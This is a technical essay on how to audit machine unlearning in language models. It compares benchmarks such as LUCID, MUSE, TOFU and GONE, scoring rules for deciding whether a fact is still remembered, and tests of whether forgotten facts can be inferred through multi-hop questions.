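Jiang et al. and Jeung et al. both assume that the model should keep shared facts. This is right when the aim is to remove the influence of particular documents. For example, a newspaper can withdraw its articles, but it has no claim to a fact that also appears in other documents, such as the year Orkney became Scottish.

The assumption fails when the aim is to remove the knowledge itself. Suppose a woman asks a developer to make a model forget her home address, which appears in a leaked customer database and on an old web page. The developer puts the database in the forget set but overlooks the web page, which stays in the retain set. LUCID would classify the address as a shared fact and drop the question about it. The model could then pass the audit and still reveal her address.

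For this aim, the auditor should start from a list of facts the model must not reveal and test all of them, whatever their source. Overlap with the retain set is still a useful warning, because if a forbidden fact appears in the retain corpus, the model may relearn it during unlearning with a method such as GDR. The developer should therefore remove the passage before starting.

Each aim also needs its own retention test. When the aim is to remove documents, shared facts are among the most important things to check, since DUSK shows how easily unlearning methods damage them. The 56,615 questions that LUCID discards could test this once someone has checked that the retain corpus answers them. When the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, the auditor should instead ask about harmless facts close to the target, such as the medical uses of Botox.

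| | Removing the influence of documents | Removing hazardous or private knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | Should stay | Should go if they are on the list of forbidden facts |
| Questions that test forgetting | Facts found only in the forget documents; the documents' wording | Every forbidden fact, whatever its source |
| Questions that test retention | Shared facts and retain-only facts | Harmless facts close to the forbidden ones |
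| Standard of comparison | A model retrained without the documents | A model that never learned the facts from any source |
| Suitable designs | LUCID with better matching; DUSK | A full list of forbidden facts; WMDP or RWKU as a partial test |
| Use of combined queries | Check that forget content doesn't disrupt permitted answers | The same check, plus mixed questions like the one about Botox |

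The standard of comparison in the right-hand column is hard to obtain for real facts, but DUSK could provide one. A researcher could add the 60 shared professors to the list of people to forget and then compare the unlearned model with one trained only on the professors unique to the retain documents.

Even with a suitable reference model, the desired answer may be unclear. Hu and colleagues point out that a retrained model might make up an answer to a question about the removed material, which users may not want. A standard reply of "I don't know" would avoid this, but it would differ from the retrained model's behaviour and might reveal that material had been removed.

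Some requests combine both aims. A newspaper archive may contain public events that other outlets also reported, along with the address of a crime victim that a court has since ordered everyone to suppress. If the address also appears in the retain data, removing all shared facts from the audit would leave it untested, while counting every shared fact as a failure would penalise the model for knowing public events. An auditor can avoid both errors by keeping every question and labelling it with whether the retain data also contains the fact and whether the model may still reveal it.

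## How is an answer judged to show remembered knowledge?

Besides well-chosen questions, an auditor needs a rule for deciding which answers show that the model remembers a fact. On MUSE's Books corpus, the choice of rule reverses the verdict on one model. Jiang and colleagues counted memorisation cases there by a ROUGE recall of 1 and by entailment, as they did on News.

| Model | MUSE, ROUGE | LUCID, ROUGE | MUSE, entailment | LUCID, entailment |
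|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 25 | 4,729 | 15 | 38,388 |
| GA with KLR | 6 | 3,490 | 7 | 32,365 |
| NPO with KLR | 4 | 3,447 | 8 | 32,332 |
| NPO with GDR | 0 | 1,435 | 34 | 18,094 |
| Task vector | 25 | 4,700 | 15 | 38,210 |

NPO with GDR has the best result in three of the four columns. It removes all of MUSE's ROUGE cases, 70% of LUCID's ROUGE cases and 53% of LUCID's entailment cases. But on MUSE's questions, the number of entailment cases rises from 15 to 34, as if unlearning had added to the model's knowledge of the novels.

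Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 15 cases to 34. Suppose all 15 original cases disappeared and all 34 later ones were new, which is the assumption most favourable to chance. Then 49 questions would have changed score, 34 of them in the same direction. Random changes would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

### Possible causes of the reversal

Jiang and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so these possible causes are conjecture. The model may have started to give the right answers in different words, which entailment can detect but strict word overlap cannot. It may also have learned shared facts from the fan encyclopedia through GDR. MUSE's questions can include those facts, while LUCID's mostly leave them out.

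Both explanations have the same weakness. None of the 34 answers contains every word of its reference answer, because any that did would also be a ROUGE case. MUSE's reference answers are a few words long and come directly from the novels, so a correct answer would usually have to use those words.

A scoring error therefore seems more likely. If unlearning left the model giving vague or broken answers, the entailment model may have labelled some of them almost arbitrarily. LUCID's entailment count could still fall, because it started at 34% of the questions and could lose more real cases than it gained false ones. Reading the 34 answers would probably show within a few minutes whether this happened.

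### Four rules, and an answer each gets wrong

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which word overlap scores a wrong answer above a right one. Asked who wrote the Harry Potter series, one model replies "J.K. Rowling is their author" and another replies "The author of the Harry Potter series is Jhon". The reference answer is "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling". If "J.K." counts as one word, the first reply matches two of the ten reference words in order and the second matches eight, so their recalls are 0.2 and 0.8. A threshold of 1 would reject both replies, including the correct one, and a threshold of 0.5 would accept only the wrong one.

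Entailment handles different wording better, but the result depends on which direction is checked. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) quote a TOFU question about which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The original answer is that she writes "in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning with NPO, the model answered "She mainly writes in English", which still gives the correct language. An entailment model that checks whether the original answer follows from this reply should score the fact as forgotten, because the reply leaves out the global audience. Checking whether the reply follows from the original answer would get this case right, but it would also accept "She writes books", which doesn't mention a language. Jiang and colleagues describe their check as testing equivalence and don't specify a direction.

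Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, so the auditor does not need to interpret a reply. However, most of the words in that answer may have nothing to do with the fact. In the Rowling example, suppose a model gives each of the first eight words a probability of 0.95 and each part of the name only 0.05. The average per token (a geometric mean, with each word as one token) is still 0.53, although the model is unlikely to produce the name.

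A general language model can also act as the judge. Li, Wang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate unlearned answers from 0 (failure) to 5 (success) on two scales. "Naturalness" measures whether the answer is fluent and logical, and "similarity" measures whether it differs enough from the original answer. Such a judge should identify "She mainly writes in English" as a rewording of the original answer. But it might also give "She mainly writes in Mandarin" a poor similarity rating because the topic and form are nearly the same, even though the language is wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that these judges agree well with people.

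None of these rules can distinguish memory from a lucky guess, such as answering "English" when asked what language a novelist writes in, so the auditor still needs the retrained reference model for comparison.

### False success through gibberish and rephrasing

Li, Wang and colleagues used two TOFU answers to show how standard scores can reward the wrong outcome. They unlearned 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors from a small Llama 3.2 model and measured answer probability, ROUGE-L and an inverted Truth Ratio, for which lower values mean better forgetting.

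| | Probability | ROUGE-L | Inverted Truth Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA: the word "always", repeated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO: "She mainly writes in English" | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Original answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

An invented author's parents are a mechanic and a florist. When asked about their professions, the GA model produces useless output, yet it gets a perfect forgetting score on all three measures. The NPO model's scores also fall sharply, although it still reveals the fact.

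Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the rephrasing to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so when unlearning makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. Suppose the original wording has a probability of 0.90, paraphrases of it have 0.06 in total, and everything else has 0.04. If unlearning cuts the original wording to 0.06 and the rest grow in proportion, the paraphrases rise to 0.56. The model would then state the fact in more than half of its answers, but rarely in the original words.

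They tested this idea in two ways. First, they sampled answers from the model before unlearning, grouped them by probability and had the judge compare them with the original answers. The most probable group was the closest in meaning. NPO's answers were almost as close as this group, and much closer than those of a retrained model. Second, they tracked the probabilities during unlearning. Both GA and NPO at first made the most probable alternatives more likely. This effect lasted under NPO, but under GA it later collapsed along with the model.

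These experiments support squeezing as a cause of rephrasing on TOFU. They don't explain the Books reversal, where entailment cases rose above their original level and the reference answers can't be paraphrased much.

### Testing the scores on models with known knowledge

Individual examples show that a score can fail, but not how often. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) measured this for 12 scores, using models whose training they controlled. They used paraphrased versions of the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% split and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters.

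One way to test a score is to compare it across two groups of 30 models. The first group was trained on data that included the facts to be forgotten, in formats such as biographies and reworded questions. The second was trained on similar data without those facts. A good score should be higher for the first group.

Next, they calculated each score for all 60 models and measured how well it separated the groups, a property they call faithfulness. They measure it as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. ROUGE has a faithfulness of 0.79, so it misorders about 190 of the 900 pairs of a model with the knowledge and one without.

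They also chose the threshold for each score that best separated the two groups. They then applied the scores to about 400 models unlearned with eight methods, and kept those that counted as unlearned on a score and had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness.

The last step was to run two stress tests on the remaining models. One was quantisation, which stores each parameter with less precision, here 4 bits, and adds no new knowledge. If the score rises afterwards, this suggests that the model already had the knowledge before quantisation. The quantisation result is the score before quantisation divided by the score after, capped at 1.

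In the relearning test, Dorna and colleagues trained both the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the forget set. If the unlearned model recovers faster than a model that is learning the facts for the first time, the earlier score probably missed some remaining knowledge. With $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ as the two models' increases in score, the result is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right).$$

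If the reference score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the unlearned model's score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, $R$ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Robustness is the harmonic mean of the two stress-test results, and the overall result is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

Extraction Strength had the highest overall score, 0.85, and MinK++, a membership inference attack, had the lowest, 0.61. Extraction Strength measures how much of the reference answer an auditor has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. A model that needs the first two words of a ten-word answer scores about 0.8, and one that needs eight scores about 0.2. The Truth Ratio was the most faithful metric, at 0.95, but scored only 0.43 on relearning. The probability of a paraphrased answer was the least faithful, at 0.71.

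The 12 scores include neither entailment nor a language model as judge, so the study doesn't show whether LUCID's entailment counts are reliable. It also tests whether a score averaged over 400 questions can classify a whole model, whereas a memorisation case judges a single answer. A score that is often wrong on single answers can still separate models well once its errors average out.

ROUGE may also work better on MUSE than it did here. Dorna and colleagues warn that on TOFU's long answers, ROUGE recall can give credit for matching sentence patterns rather than facts, while MUSE's answers are often a single word.

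### Activation patching

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) extended this test to 20 scores and 150 unlearned models. One of the 20 is the paper's own Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which measures knowledge inside the model instead of in its answers. Computing it requires the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference.

The method first runs the original model on a question and its correct answer, and records the probability the model assigns to the key words of the answer. It then repeats the run, but at one layer replaces the original model's activations with those of the retrained reference. If the answer becomes much less probable, that layer carries knowledge that the reference lacks. Finally, it repeats the replacement using the unlearned model's activations. If the answer remains probable, the knowledge is still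 recoverable from those activations.

Let $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ and $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$ be the drops in average log-probability when the activations at layer $l$ come from the reference and the unlearned model. The score for one question is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l \,\rho_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l} \text{ limited to the range 0 to 1,}$$

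summed over the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it has gone as completely as in the reference.

In one example, a model trained to prefer replies such as "I don't know" is asked a question whose answer is "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference's activations lower the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by only 0.299, so $\rho_{13}$ is 0.23. The UDS over all layers is 0.209. By contrast, Logit Lens, a simpler method that converts each layer's activations directly into word predictions, gives 0.801 on the same scale, which suggests that most of the knowledge is gone. According to Lee, Kim and Jo, the scores differ because unlearning changed the form of the activations without removing what they encode.

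When measuring robustness, Dorna and colleagues penalise a score only if it rises after quantisation, or rises faster than the reference's during relearning. Lee, Kim and Jo also penalise the opposite changes. If a ROUGE score falls from 0.4 to 0.3 after quantisation, the older formula gives a perfect 1, while theirs gives $1 - 0.1/0.7$, or 0.86.

| | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness, Lee, Kim and Jo | Overall, Lee, Kim and Jo |
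|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | – | – | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CKA | – | – | 0.65 | 0.05 |

UDS ranked first, and CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two models' activations, ranked last. Extraction Strength was again the best of the scores that use only a model's output. The overall results for the Truth Ratio and ROUGE dropped sharply, mainly because of relearning. The ranking of scores therefore depends on how the test is designed, just as the ranking of unlearning methods depends on the audit.

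The result for UDS is promising but needs independent confirmation, because its inventors ran the comparison and chose the new robustness formula. Both studies also tested the scores on the same small model and the same fictional authors.

### DCUE and the missing reference

TOFU's forget quality and UDS both use a retrained reference model, which a developer of a large model rarely has. Miao and colleagues designed Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE) to work without one. It applies to a common case in which a developer fine-tunes an openly available model on private data and later has to remove some of that data.

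DCUE first uses GPT-4o mini to pick out the words that carry each answer, such as "J.K. Rowling". In a manual check of 200 forget answers, 97% of the selections were right. DCUE then records the probabilities that the unlearned model and the open model give to those words, and measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as TOFU does.

Part of this gap comes from fine-tuning on the retained data. DCUE estimates that part by measuring the same gap on validation questions, which resemble the private data but were not used in fine-tuning. If the gap is 0.35 on the forget questions and 0.20 on the validation questions, the corrected gap is 0.15. DCUE converts the corrected gap into a p-value, which the auditor interprets the same way as TOFU's forget quality.

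In tests on TOFU with Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, retrained models scored near 1 on DCUE and models without any unlearning scored near 0, but DCUE was much less informative about the models in between. On the 10% split, Llama-2 scored about $10^{-33}$ before unlearning, and the best of six methods raised this only to about $10^{-30}$. Miao and colleagues conclude that current methods don't fully remove the knowledge. They may be right, but scores this small don't measure how much each method removed. The scores also depend on the size of the forget set, as TOFU's forget quality does. Without any unlearning, Llama-2 scored about $10^{-8}$ on the 2% split and $10^{-51}$ on the 20% split.

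DCUE could also give a good score to a broken model. If a model gives tiny probabilities to every correct answer, the gaps on the forget and validation questions will both be large, and the difference between them could be close to zero. The robustness tests wouldn't reveal this, because Miao and colleagues ran them on retrained models.

### What an outside auditor can use

The more informative scores tend to require more access to the model.

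| Score | What the auditor needs besides the questions and reference answers |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | The model's answers |
| Entailment | The model's answers and an entailment model |
| Language model as judge | The model's answers, a judge model, and permission to show it the forget material |
| Answer probability, Truth Ratio | The model's probabilities for text the auditor chooses |
| Extraction Strength | The ability to start the model's answer and let it continue |
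| DCUE | Token probabilities, the open model before fine-tuning, and similar data that the developer did not use for fine-tuning |
| UDS | The internal activations of the original and unlearned models, and a retrained reference |

An auditor who can only send questions to a chat service is limited to the first three. Even with token probabilities, an outsider using DCUE has to trust what the developer says it left out of fine-tuning. An auditor who only wants to rank models can use UDS without the retrained reference. In Lee, Kim and Jo's test, this shorter version ranked the 150 models almost the same way as the full one (rank correlation 0.994), but its values no longer measure how close a model is to full removal.

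### Reporting both error rates

Whichever score the auditor chooses, the report should state its false alarm rate and its miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of answers that the rule counts as memorisation when the model doesn't hold the fact. The miss rate is the share that it fails to count when the model does hold the fact. Auditors can estimate both using models trained with and without the target facts, as Dorna and colleagues did, but they should score individual answers at the threshold used in the audit. The area under the ROC curve can't replace these rates because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

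If $f$ is the false alarm rate, $m$ the miss rate and $c$ the share of answers counted as cases, the estimated share of facts that the model still holds is

$$p = \frac{c - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

On LUCID's Books questions, NPO with GDR lowered the share of entailment cases from 34.3% to 16.2%, a reduction of 53%. Jiang and colleagues do not report the entailment rule's error rates. If we assume, purely for illustration, a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%, the estimated share of remembered facts falls from 34.7% to 8.8%, a reduction of 75%.

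The correction assumes that the error rates are the same before and after unlearning, which may not be true. Unlearned models produce rephrased and broken answers that ordinary models rarely give, and scoring rules handle these answers worst. Auditors should also have people read a random sample of the unlearned model's answers, including some that the rule counted as forgotten, and report how often the readers disagreed with the rule.

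## Is a fact forgotten if the model can still infer it?

Each of LUCID's questions starts from a single triple, so the audit can miss a fact that follows from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning, a model may fail to identify Ron and Ginny Weasley as siblings but still name Arthur and Molly Weasley as the parents of both. A user who asks about the parents can then infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

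*How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?* lists LUCID, under its former name HANKER, among benchmarks that focus on "flat, sentence-level knowledge". That description fits LUCID's questions but not its method, which extracts a graph. LUCID uses the graph to list and compare facts and never follows the links from one fact to the next.

### Questions that follow the links

Suppose a developer wants to remove the triple (Ron Weasley, sister, Ginny Weasley). The graph also contains Ginny's marriage to Harry Potter and the names of her parents and Ron's. A program can then produce several kinds of question by moving through the graph:

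| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is Ron Weasley's sister? | Ginny |
| Multi-hop | Who is the husband of Ron's sister? | Harry Potter |
| Reverse | Whose sister is Ginny Weasley? | Ron, or any of her five other brothers |
| Alias | Who is Ronald Bilius Weasley's sister? | Ginny |
| Supporting facts | Who are Ron's parents? Who are Ginny's? | Arthur and Molly, both times |

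A multi-hop question chains two or more facts, and here the target fact is one of them. If the model answers "Harry Potter", it probably still connects Ron with Ginny, although it may instead have learned directly that Harry is Ron's brother-in-law. In the questions about parents, the target fact is the conclusion. A person could infer from correct answers that Ron and Ginny are siblings, but those answers don't show that the model makes the connection itself.

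The reverse question in the table is a poor one because it has six correct answers. A relation such as "capital of" works better, since it has one answer in each direction.

Two papers from 2024 introduced this line of work. In June, Qiu and colleagues presented PISTOL, a benchmark of linked synthetic contracts. According to *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), PISTOL varies the density of the links to study their effect on unlearning. In October, Wu and colleagues introduced the term "deep unlearning" for the stronger aim of making the target fact impossible to deduce from the facts the model keeps. They used fictional people and fixed rules of deduction, such as the rule that two children of the same parent are siblings. Fixed rules make it clear whether a fact can be deduced, but they leave out evidence that only makes a fact likely.

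### Measuring what the remaining facts reveal

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the fixed rules with a second language model that judges how strongly the remaining facts support the target. They first collect those facts from the unlearned model, using YAGO3-10, a public database of over a million triples, as a guide:

1. Start from the target's head entity and list the entities within three links of it in the database.
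2. Ask the unlearned model whether each possible relation holds between the head and each listed entity, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options.
3. Keep the triples that the model confirms with enough confidence, and repeat the search from the entities they lead to.
4. Discard everything that is not on a chain of at most three facts from the head of the target to its tail.

What remains is the supporting subgraph. It includes the target triple itself if the model still confirms it.

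Wei and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the three answer probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{i} P_i \log_2 P_i.$$

Entropy $H$ is 0 when the model gives one option all the probability and about 1.58 when it splits it equally among the three. A triple enters the subgraph if "Yes" is the most probable answer and $H$ is at most 1. An entropy of 0.25 means that "Yes" has a probability of about 0.96, while at the cut-off of 1 that probability can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.77.

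These values are useful only if a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. Llama 3 was very underconfident, with an average gap of 0.475 between its confidence and its accuracy. Rescaling the probabilities reduced the gap to 0.031. For Qwen2.5, the second model in the study, the gap fell from 0.083 to 0.067.

OpenAI's o4-mini then rates from 0 to 5 how well the subgraph supports the target. It is instructed to treat every triple in the subgraph as true and use no outside knowledge. A rating of 3 or more means someone could reasonably infer the target.

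One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. The table gives the entropies before and after unlearning.

| Triple | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| (B+H Architects, created, Brookfield Place) | 0.252 | 1.127 |
| (B+H Architects, is known for, Brookfield Office Properties) | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| (Brookfield Office Properties, owns, Brookfield Place) | 0.110 | 0.441 |

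The target fact's entropy rose above the cut-off, so a test of that fact alone would count it as forgotten. But the model still gave "Yes" a probability of about 0.9 for each of the other two facts, and the judge inferred the target fact from them.

The example also shows that such an inference can be unreliable, because an architecture firm can be known for its work with a property company without having designed every building the company owns. An entropy of 1.127 also doesn't prove that the direct fact is gone, since "Yes" could still have a probability as high as 0.72.

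Some of the other examples involve rewording more than inference. The fact that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers counted as forgotten on its own, but the model still confirmed that he "works at" Wanderers. An auditor could catch this with a paraphrase, without a graph.

### Checking the judge against people

To check the judge, Wei and colleagues took 50 targets with their subgraphs and randomly hid some triples to vary the strength of the evidence. The judge rated each case three times, and three PhD students rated the same cases under the same instructions. The judge's average ratings correlated strongly with the students'. The researchers also read the judge's reasoning in all 50 cases and found no sign that it used outside knowledge.

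The human raters were not always right in their largest disagreements with the judge. In one case, the target triple was one of the 47 triples in the subgraph. The judge gave a score of 5, but the human rating was 0 because the reader had missed the triple. In another, the judge gave 1 and the human rating was 4 for the claim that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The human rating relied on a chain that placed Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County in the town of Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. The middle step wrongly puts a county inside a town. Because raters must accept every triple as true, they can reach a correct conclusion from a model's mistakes.

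### How far did single-fact tests overstate forgetting?

For each of 200 targets per model, Wei and colleagues compared the judge's rating before unlearning, $f_{\text{pre}}$, with its rating afterwards, $f_{\text{unl}}$. The Unlearning Effectiveness Score is the average of

$$\frac{f_{\text{pre}} - f_{\text{unl}}}{f_{\text{pre}}}.$$

If the rating falls from 5 to 4, the score is 0.2. The judge received only the target triple in one calculation of the score and the whole subgraph in the other.

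They used five methods: GA, NPO, random labels (training on random tokens in place of the right answer), NegGrad+ (GA combined with ordinary training on retain facts) and SCRUB (which also keeps the model close to the original on retain facts). The table shows results for training on the Yes/No/Unknown questions with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters.

| Method | Llama 3, target alone | Llama 3, with subgraph | Qwen2.5, target alone | Qwen2.5, with subgraph |
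|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.474 | 0.289 |
| Random labels | 0.091 | 0.059 | 0.016 | −0.025 |
| NPO | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.055 | 0.004 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.433 | 0.324 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| SCRUB | 0.108 | 0.032 | 0.914 | 0.777 |

Wei and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model, method, question format and training technique. The score was lower with the subgraph in all 40, by at least 20% in 33 of them and by more than 30% in 27.

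These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because many scores were close to zero from the start. In one combination, random labels scored 0.027 with the target alone and 0.007 with the subgraph, a 74% fall, but the method had barely worked by either measure. Across the 40 combinations, the average difference is about 0.09 out of a maximum of 1. Scores are very consistently lower with the subgraph, but the choice of method and model often matters more than the choice of test. For example, switching tests changes NPO's score on Llama 3 by 0.105, while switching models changes its score by more than 0.5.

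The score fell least, in relative terms, where unlearning had also damaged the surrounding knowledge. Full training with NegGrad+ on Llama 3 scored 0.956 with the target alone and 0.904 with the subgraph, a fall of about 5%. But the model gave the same answers as before to only 17.5% of the questions about nearby facts that unlearning should not have affected.

### Asking the unlearned model to make the inference

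In Wei and colleagues' method, the judge makes the inference. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves this step to the unlearned model and checks whether the model gives the target's name.

The program builds a graph from the model's own answers before unlearning. For Stephen King, it asks the model who he is, turns the reply into triples, and then asks about the new entities in those triples. It follows fewer entities at each step to keep the graph from growing too large. It also asks the model whether two names, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", refer to the same person, and merges them if so.

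The questions become longer as the program moves through the graph:

- One hop: name the author of *The Shining*.
- Two hops: name the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.
- Three hops: name the author of the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel.

Shah and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with the people from RWKU as targets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the methods.

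| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Share of correct answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 98.6 | 20.1 | 20% |
| Two hops | 97.2 | 27.0 | 28% |
| Three hops | 84.1 | 33.9 | 40% |

The original model did worse on longer questions, but models unlearned with each of the 12 methods scored higher on three-hop questions than on one-hop ones. Replacing the middle entity with another of its names raised the average two-hop score by a further 2.4 points. Asking the model to solve the question step by step made almost no difference.

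To explain the pattern, Shah and colleagues decoded the model's activations into words. For a one-hop question, the answer appeared mostly in the middle layers. For a two-hop question, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They suggest, as a candidate explanation, that unlearning disrupts the usual route to an answer but leaves other routes open.

A simpler explanation is that the longer questions contain more clues. A model may connect the Overlook Hotel directly with Stephen King, without first identifying the book. The unlearning would still have failed, because the model reveals the name, but the result would then be weak evidence of reasoning. Some correct answers may also be guesses, and it is unclear how many because there is no reference model retrained without the forgotten data.

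### Reverse questions and other structures

Dahal and colleagues built GONE from triples in Wikidata and ConceptNet. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,614 direct, paraphrased, reverse, two-hop and three-hop questions, and Dahal and colleagues kept only those the original models could answer. The unlearning methods train only on the direct questions, so the rest test whether forgetting extends beyond those questions. Retained facts are scored by ROUGE-L recall, and forgetting is scored as 1 minus that recall.

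| | Direct | Reverse | Multi-hop | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral, before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral, GA | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Mistral, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

Dahal and colleagues propose NEDS, which combines NPO with ordinary training on about ten related facts per target. It has the best overall result, but its perfect scores only mean that its answers shared no words with the references, so gibberish would also score perfectly.

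The reverse questions are the most informative part of the benchmark. On both models, every method that scored above 0.4 on direct questions scored lower on reverse ones. GA on Mistral removed nearly all the direct answers and none of the reverse ones. The gap is probably because GA and NPO lower the probability of a particular answer. Training a model not to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France doesn't make it less likely to answer "France" when asked which country has Paris as its capital.

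Most multi-hop audits use simple chains. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added five other logical structures and wrote the questions with GPT-4o, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter novels. They measured forgetting as the percentage of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removes, so a negative value means accuracy rose. The table shows results for two methods on Llama 3.1, along with invented examples about Ron's sister. PALU makes the model less certain about the first tokens of an answer.

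| Structure | Example | Task vector | PALU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Who is Ron's sister? | 59.0 | 21.0 |
| Chain | Who is the husband of Ron's sister? | 63.5 | 11.3 |
| Applying a rule | The school writes to every prefect's sister. Who gets a letter when Ron becomes a prefect? | 52.7 | −26.0 |
| Same person, other name | Who is Ronald Bilius Weasley's sister? | 39.8 | 76.0 |
| Shared property | Whom do Ron and Percy both have as a sister? | 69.4 | 80.6 |
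| Elimination | Ron's sister is Luna, Hermione or Ginny, but not Luna or Hermione. Who is she? | 34.9 | 78.6 |
| Failed condition | Only people without a sister may enter. May Ron enter? | 27.6 | 14.6 |

These results complicate the finding that more hops expose more knowledge. Qian and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and method, and in 8 of them chain questions showed more forgetting than single-fact questions. The structures that expose the knowledge also vary. Elimination questions were among the two most revealing structures for GA, NPO and task vectors on all three models, but they were among the least revealing for PALU on Llama 3.1.

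In 17 of the 18 combinations, at least one of the six structures showed less forgetting than the single-fact questions. This is partly expected because the lowest of six uncertain estimates of forgetting will usually be below a seventh. Some structures are also easier to guess. A model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time by chance, and a carelessly written elimination question gives away the answer, so a retrained reference matters even more here.

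### Removing the supporting facts

If the supporting facts reveal the target, a developer can try to remove some of them as well. Wang and colleagues test this with a measure based on supporting paths, which are chains of facts that together imply the target. A path is only as strong as its weakest fact, so its confidence is

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.8 that he is Ginny's father. The path's confidence is 0.8. If unlearning lowers the second value to 0.2, the path's score is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. If the model answers a question about either fact incorrectly, the path gets the full score of 1. The average over all paths and targets is again called the Unlearning Effectiveness Score, although the calculation differs from that of Wei and colleagues.

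Removing every supporting fact would delete far more than necessary, because removing one fact from a path is enough to break it. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that includes at least one from each path. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove lower-confidence facts.

They tested the idea with the 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels that had the most supporting paths. The table shows the results for NPO with GDR. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered the same way as before.

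| Model | What the developer removed | Supporting paths broken | Nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 |
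| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Removing only the minimum cut preserved much more nearby knowledge than removing all the supporting facts. It broke nearly as many paths on Qwen but left many intact on Gemma. Removing all the supporting facts with plain GA severely damaged Gemma. The model scored 1.000 on broken paths but zero on both nearby facts and a reasoning test, although its general knowledge, measured by MMLU, barely changed.

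That perfect score shows a weakness in the measure. The paths exclude the target itself, so the score rises only when the model loses other facts, most of which nobody asked to remove. Reporting a retention score alongside it is therefore even more important than it is for an ordinary forgetting score.

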